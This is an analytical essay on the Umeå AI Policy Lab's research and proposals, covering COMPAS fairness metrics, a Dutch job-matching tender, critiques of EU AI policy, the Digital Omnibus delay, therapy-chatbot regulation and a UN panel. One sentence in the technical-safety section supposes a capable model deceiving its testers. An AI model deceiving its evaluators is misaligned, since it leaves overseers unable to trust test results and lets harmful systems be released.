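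The score is equally reliable for both groups, yet a person who does not reoffend is much more likely to get a bad score in the first group. Northpointe's measure is calculated among the people COMPAS flagged, and ProPublica's among the people who did not reoffend. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no score can equalise PPV, TPR and the false-positive rate at once. Flagging 40% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 60% could lower its false-positive rate to 27%, but reoffenders in the two groups would then have different chances of being missed. In Florida the gap was wider than in this example because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, about 72% compared with 52% of white reoffenders. That tends to happen when both groups face the same cut-off and one has higher scores overall.

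A Glass-Box monitor could check any of these rates, but somebody would first have to choose which ones should be equal.

### What the framework adds

Context matters because the formula takes p as given. ProPublica's data recorded new charges, not new crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the figures overstate the difference in reoffending. COMPAS could then predict arrests equally well for both groups and still be unfair. Resources matter too, because a defendant may lose months of freedom to a false positive, while a missed reoffender may harm a future victim. A court can't determine how to weigh these harms from an error rate alone.

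The dispute over power is also about responsibility. Both sides agreed that judges could ignore the score, but ProPublica thought judges would tend to follow it even when told not to give it too much weight. The framework defines power as something actors have and treats current AI systems as unlikely to count as actors, yet it describes ProPublica as thinking that COMPAS has too much power. It would be more consistent, and closer to Dignum's view, to say that Northpointe and the officials who approved COMPAS have power over judges through the score.

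The framework can also expose gaps in research. Aler Tubella and colleagues apply it to two studies of YouTube, one of which found that recommendations steer users to a small share of the videos. That study simulated viewers who mostly follow the recommendations. But real viewers choose what to watch, and their choices probably shape later recommendations. The study therefore can't show whether the concentration is unfair or partly reflects which videos people like.

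Aler Tubella and colleagues present the framework as morally neutral preparation for a moral judgement. They suggest comparing different parties' descriptions and then trying to reach a joint assessment. This may work when the parties have misunderstood each other. But Northpointe and ProPublica really disagreed about whether a risk score should reflect existing inequalities or help to correct them, and filling in the framework's seven parts does not resolve that. The framework also doesn't determine whose descriptions to include. The paper itself isn't quite neutral, since it suggests changing the criteria to counter racial inequality. This is close to ProPublica's position, which may be right but needs a moral argument to support it.

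Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. He wants researchers to examine the organisations and politics around a system instead. This supports the Umeå approach, but dropping the statistics would be a mistake. ProPublica's case against Northpointe would have been much weaker without the false-positive rates.

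### Studies of public services

The gap between a developer and an agency can open before anyone writes code. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) studied a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. They analysed the six of its 17 documents that dealt with system requirements. A "misabstraction" is a simplified description that leaves out something essential and causes trouble when people use the result. Dignum is the paper's only author from Umeå, and the other four are at Delft, so it is at most partly the lab's work.

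They found gaps at every level they examined. The tender states that match quality will increase, but it sets no measure of quality or minimum standard and doesn't require the supplier to compare results between groups. It lets caseworkers give feedback on matches but doesn't make clear whether they will be able to see the reasons for those matches. It covers privacy and security in detail but doesn't mention discrimination law.

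It also provides no way for jobseekers to complain about the system. De Troya and colleagues suggest that the supplier has no reason to build a complaints function, so jobseekers would have to use UWV's general channels, where the staff may know little about the system. Some might give up, and the bad recommendations would continue. Caseworkers who can't interpret the matches may also stay silent, which could lead the developers to conclude that the system is working well.

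Nobody had built the system at the time of the study, so these harms are predictions. An omission from the tender doesn't prove that UWV neglected the issue. Discrimination law applies whether or not a tender mentions it, and the paper acknowledges that UWV may already have a complaints procedure. Interviews with UWV's staff would have helped. Still, the central point is sound, because a supplier can meet the contract without doing anything beyond it, and the agency will find it hard to blame the supplier afterwards.

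Bertilla Fabris wrote *Fairness inside and out* with Mayesha Tasnim of the University of Amsterdam. According to its abstract in the AI Policy Lab's *Pioneering Research in and for AI Policy*, the article outlines a framework for modelling and simulating public allocation systems. It treats the allocation mechanism as an interface with the public, and sometimes a barrier. The article proposes a way to study such systems and does not report findings about a particular one.

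Tasnim's separate research on school places in Amsterdam shows why it matters how people respond to an allocation system. The city introduced a guarantee to help pupils who got none of their preferred schools. According to the University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026), Tasnim found that the guarantee can give families a reason to misstate their preferences. Well-informed or confident families may gain from this while those who answer honestly lose out, and if many families do it, the city may be unable to honour the guarantee. Tasnim also surveyed 140 parents and found that explaining the risks can discourage them from misstating their preferences. An audit of the algorithm alone could easily miss these effects. A simulation with many different families might reveal them if the simulated parents behave enough like real ones.

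Little of the Umeå work on public services examines systems in use. *ACROCPoLis* reanalyses a published dispute, De Troya and colleagues read a tender, and Fabris and Tasnim propose a framework. Jason Tucker's comparison of Nordic strategies for AI in health covers what governments plan, not what happens to patients. Dignum had a small part in an investigation by journalists into a live system, which was used for risk scoring in Swedish welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* lists her among eight outside experts who reviewed parts of it.

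If Swedish agencies buy more AI under the 2026 national strategy, the tender study is the easiest of these to act on. Before signing a contract, an agency could require error rates for different groups, reasons that caseworkers can understand, and a named official who can reverse decisions. Researchers could then follow one such system from the tender to the first appeals and see whether the official ever reverses one.

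## What the lab says about AI law and policy

Agencies can write such conditions into their contracts, but careless ones will probably do so only if the law requires it. The lab's policy papers are about what the law should require of agencies that use AI and companies that sell it. Some of the papers sharply criticise the European Union's approach.

### The argument of *AI Policy for Whom?*

The most radical of these papers is *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), in which Ericson, Carli and two other researchers at the lab argue that current AI policy serves companies better than the public. They call their alternative "explicitly anti-capitalist".

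The lab's researchers think Western law assumes a self-sufficient individual who knows her own interests and can defend them. In their view, lawmakers started from the market they wanted and imagined the people who would make it work, rather than observing how people behave. A market needs buyers and sellers whose agreement is clear and binding, so the law treats people as able to give such agreement.

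The law assumes that a person can look after herself, so it gives her rights and leaves her to use them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may collect her data if she gives informed consent. Ericson and colleagues argue that AI systems are too complex, and flows of data too opaque, for such consent to mean much. People who don't fit the law's model can get special protection, but only if the law first labels them vulnerable, which carries a stigma, while everyone else is held to choices they may not have understood.

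Consent also does little to prevent harms to groups. If 10,000 tenants let a company analyse how they pay their bills, the company can make a good guess about a tenant who refused, because her job and street are similar to those of many who agreed. Her refusal doesn't protect her, and she has no obvious complaint against any of the tenants who agreed.

The last step is about penalties. Regulators rely mainly on fines, which a large firm can treat as a cost of doing business and which do little to repair the harm. Ericson and colleagues propose that regulators also suspend systems, exclude firms from public contracts, keep public registers of high-risk systems, and force companies to accept audits or redesign their products. They also propose that workers and residents help design systems and have the power to halt harmful ones, and that governments fund public alternatives, including community-run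 data pools, computing power for civil society and cooperatives, and AI labs modelled on public broadcasters.

Most of these remedies don't depend on the anti-capitalist label. The paper says that nobody has to be a socialist to support them, and cites Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes as economists who wanted the state to restrain business. The label matters more for the paper's advice that policymakers be "sceptical, even antagonistic" towards capital. That seems unwise for a regulator, who has to hear a company's case fairly and defend the decision in court. It may also draw attention away from public authorities, which cause some of the harm. Gothenburg's school-placement failure happened in a public service, and the family in the housing example would be no better off if the city had built the system itself.

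Ericson and colleagues also object to a style of government that translates values into metrics. Dignum has spent years on methods that come close to this, such as Glass-Box with its 30% rule for mortgages. The objection and the methods are compatible if borrowers can dispute the threshold. Glass-Box makes this possible but does not guarantee it.

### How the argument fares against the EU AI Act

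The paper's main targets include the EU AI Act, which sets duties according to a system's risk. Ericson and colleagues write that the Act has no framework for assessing "communal, group-based, or systemic risks". This is wrong about the law the EU adopted in 2024, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The paper supports its wider claim about collective harms with a 2022 opinion by the law professor Lilian Edwards, who wrote it before the draft contained these rules.

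Article 27 of the Act also deals with groups. It requires public bodies and some private firms to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. Our city would have to identify the groups its ranking system is likely to affect, describe the harm they might suffer, and explain how it would supervise the system and handle complaints. De Troya and colleagues found no route for complaints in the Dutch employment service's tender, which this duty would have required someone to consider.

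The criticism of consent fits data protection law better than the AI Act, but it is too sweeping even for data protection law. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data, and a city would not normally rely on it, because an applicant for a flat can hardly refuse. Under the AI Act, the applicant cannot waive the supplier's duties by ticking a box. The Act also allows some collective action, since it extends an EU directive under which consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people. But that directive applies to traders, so the family probably couldn't use it against the city.

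Some of the remedies already exist, at least in part.

| Remedy | What EU law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending systems | National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, and the Commission can make a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model | People affected can complain but cannot force a halt |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Procurement law lets authorities reject a firm for grave professional misconduct | The AI Act has no such penalty of its own |
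| Public registers | An EU database will list most high-risk systems and their use by public bodies | The public cannot see the entries on policing, migration and border control |
| Forced audits | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | For most high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers check their own systems |
| Public data and computing | The EU invests in computing centres called AI factories | Communities have no right to run them or to decide what they are for |

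The claim about fines depends on how well regulators enforce the law. The maximum fine is 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches. Even if every fine were the maximum, a company that gained 1% of its turnover from a breach in the second category would profit on average if its chance of being fined were below one in three. Ericson and colleagues give no figures on how often regulators catch offenders, so they haven't shown that fines fail. But they are right that a suspension is harder to budget for than a fine.

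The remaining, narrower complaint is that the city must assess the harm its system may do to large families but need not consult them, and that Article 27 doesn't specify how bad the findings must be before the city has to stop. The systemic-risk rules cover a small number of very capable models, so they would not apply to a simple ranking program, even if every city in Europe used it.

The Act also does little about who owns the technology. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that Article 27 does not require deployers to assess every cloud contract, data centre or partnership between AI companies. It recommends giving workers' representatives and affected communities enough information to test whether safeguards work. This is close to what the Umeå researchers want, and people can support it without opposing capitalism.

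### "AI first" or "purpose first"

By contrast, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) mainly aims to get more organisations to use AI, which it presents as a "unique window of opportunity" for the EU. According to Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* (2025), the strategy sets up eleven sector programmes and further measures on small firms, AI literacy and advanced models. Its "AI first" policy encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision, while weighing the benefits and risks.

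In *AI first to purpose first*, which the AI Policy Lab published on its AIPEX forum, Dignum, Carli and three colleagues argue that the strategy puts speed and competitiveness above democratic values and benefit to society. Dignum prefers to ask first whether AI is the best option at all, which she calls "question zero". According to Digital Watch's *An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a report on a conference session, she wants people to use AI because they should, not just because they can.

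The two approaches are closer than their names suggest, since an agency that considers AI first can still decide against it. They differ in what people look at before deciding. If a city with a long housing queue begins with AI, it will probably ask how software could rank applicants faster. If it begins with question zero, it may notice that the queue is long because there aren't enough flats, a shortage that ranking applicants can't fix.

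The case for the Commission is mainly economic. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of complicated rules. There is some evidence that digital rules can do economic harm. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by about half. Some of the lost apps may have had little value, and the study is about privacy law, not AI law. Still, the harm was real, and *AI Policy for Whom?* treats the idea that regulation stifles innovation as little more than a slogan.

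Businesses disagree about whether rules are a problem. In *Helpdesk for AI policy?* (2025), TechSverige, which represents Sweden's technology industry, welcomes the shift "from regulation to actual application". But at the session that Digital Watch describes, Eltjo Poort of the IT firm CGI said that clear rules speed up innovation because firms spend less time worrying about whether they comply. Poort also pointed out that the AI Act concentrates on a system's providers and deployers, and covers the consultants who fit it into an organisation in less detail. Responsibility can therefore become unclear at this stage too.

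### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The proposal was part of a wider plan to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. Carli, Titareva and Dignum ask in the title of a 2026 AIPEX paper, *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus' Impact on the EU AI Act*, whether this is "Simplification or Dilution?" In the introduction, they call the Act a milestone and an effort to ground innovation in human rights, a much more favourable view than the one in *AI Policy for Whom?*, which Carli and Dignum also co-wrote.

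The amendment to the EU AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the delay is 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

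The guide also notes that the Omnibus did not roll back anything already in force. The Omnibus made the law stricter in places. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions, effective 2 December 2026, on AI for making child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, gained sole authority over certain AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*.

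The law firm Lewis Silkin defended the Commission's original proposal as "calibration, not capitulation". In *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), it pointed out that the technical standards were unfinished and national authorities still had to hire and train staff. This is a decent argument for a delay, since a supplier can't easily show that it meets a standard nobody has written. The Commission first wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of the standards. The fixed dates in the final law are better in this respect, because slow work on standards can't postpone the duties further unless lawmakers vote for it.

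But the delay disadvantages the people the Act is meant to protect. If the city switches on its ranking system in early 2027, Article 27 will not yet require it to assess the effect on large families. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Suppliers to public authorities must comply eventually, but a private employer could keep using an older hiring system. A later start therefore lets more systems enter the market under the old rules, which is hard to call simplification.

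### Regulating therapy chatbots

The lab's most specific proposal is about people who use chatbots for emotional support. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) wrote *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* just after parents had told a US Senate committee about children who harmed themselves or died after talking to chatbots. They argue that companies design these products to seem caring and always available, and that people naturally come to trust them. A user may begin with harmless questions and move on to serious personal problems. They say it is unfair to expect users to resist a product built to win their trust, and that responsibility therefore lies first with the makers and the regulators.

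Dignum and colleagues suggest limiting the length of conversations and the number a user can have per day, deleting past chats, and repeating reminders that the chatbot is not a therapist or a friend. They say chatbots should also block or redirect dangerous topics and avoid simulating empathy. They admit that these are partial solutions, since frustrated users may find workarounds or turn to unregulated products.

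Some of the measures could also do harm. A fixed time limit might end a conversation just as someone begins to talk about suicide, when the chatbot should be putting them in touch with a person. The ban on memory and empathy is also doubtful for products meant for therapy. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, adults who used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot had a larger drop in symptoms of depression than people on a waiting list, and they reported a bond with it much like the one patients have with a therapist. Researchers supervised the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot is safe, but it suggests having separate rules for supervised medical products and for general chatbots that people use as therapists. That would fit the group's own view that a norm needs a specific context.

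### A research roadmap and a UN panel

The lab also studies how governments get their evidence. *Roadmap for AI Policy Research*, which has 30 authors, was published by the lab with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In it, Dignum, Régis and colleagues (2025) set out a shared research agenda after a November 2024 summit in Stockholm. They want policy to rest on evidence, but they count theory and arguments about fundamental rights as evidence, along with data. Their priorities include how to measure the benefits and risks of AI, how to govern it across borders, and what different sectors need. These topics are sensible, but so broad that they seem to exclude little AI policy research.

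At the conference session on the roadmap, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson warned against a single system of global rules, because powerful companies would probably capture it. Anne Flanagan, a former EU policymaker, suggested that countries keep their own rules and make sure these can work together.

The lab advised the United Nations, which had asked for comments on its plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In *Submission to the United Nations*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025) recommended a panel of 35 to 50 experts from many disciplines and regions, with fixed annual funding so that no government could pressure it by withholding money. A quarter or half of the members would change every two to four years. The panel could give advice without being asked, which matters because governments may prefer not to ask about their own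 systems.

The submission also proposes that the panel act as an "AI Accountability Board" that resolves disputes about discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. This would be a mistake, because a few dozen scientists couldn't handle the cases, and a government that had lost one would have reason to distrust the panel's next report. The submission also calls for a yearly summit to set policy priorities, "modeled after the IPCC", the UN's climate science panel. But the IPCC assesses research and leaves policy to governments, which negotiate at separate climate summits, and that separation would be worth copying.

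### Technical safety and society

In February 2026, Dignum co-hosted a session at the AI Impact Summit in India on what technical safety leaves out. According to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), she said that work on aligning and testing models needs to continue, but doesn't settle whether a system helps or harms people once it is in use. In her view, AI systems do harm partly because of flaws in the model or its data, but also because they are "embedded in institutional, economic and political systems".

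Yannis Ioannidis, the president of the computing society ACM, disagreed. He distinguished the safety of AI from the safety of its use, and said that the technology itself raises no social issue. He would regulate the input data and the uses of the output, but leave developers free to innovate. It is hard to separate the technology from its data when a system learns, because the choice of data largely determines what the technology is. In the housing example, the model was already faulty before any caseworker used it.

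Dignum's view explains most of the cases the Umeå researchers study, but it works less well for very capable models. A model that deceives its testers could do serious damage even in a well-run organisation, and a better complaints process wouldn't prevent that. Institutions still matter because somebody has to decide whether to release the model, but they need technical work to understand what they are releasing.

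In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, Dignum put more weight on the choice to build AI at all. She said people usually treat AI like the weather, as something they can prepare for but not change. She also said that money invested in AI, including public money and pensions, is money not invested in something else, which is a fair point about any large investment. Her claim that AI investment is "definitely a pyramid scheme" is a forecast about returns, and she offered little evidence for it.

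### Signs of influence

The EU has not followed the lab's advice on the main questions. It has kept its "AI first" strategy and delayed the high-risk duties. The Swedish government has had more success pushing in the opposite direction, for simpler rules. In *Sweden's AI strategy*, it says that its proposals influenced the simplification package of late 2025. The clearest sign of Dignum's work in EU law comes from before the lab existed. She was one of 52 members of the Commission's expert group on AI, which wrote the 2019 ethics guidelines that the AI Act's preamble refers to.

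Some policies have matched the lab's proposals, but the lab may have had little influence on them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members. That size is within the range the lab suggested, but many others had also responded to the consultation. The Assembly told the panel to summarise research without prescribing policy and gave it no role in disputes. California now requires companion chatbots to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, much as Dignum, Ericson and Tucker proposed, but the state legislature passed the bill before their article appeared.

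Lourino Chemane, who leads the work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, told the summit in India that Dignum was the leading expert on the team drafting it, with support from UNESCO. He did not say which parts came from Dignum. He said AI governance has to protect people and look beyond technical measures such as accuracy. The AI strategy was still a draft, but he hoped that in 2026 the government would approve a wider digital transformation strategy that would include this work.
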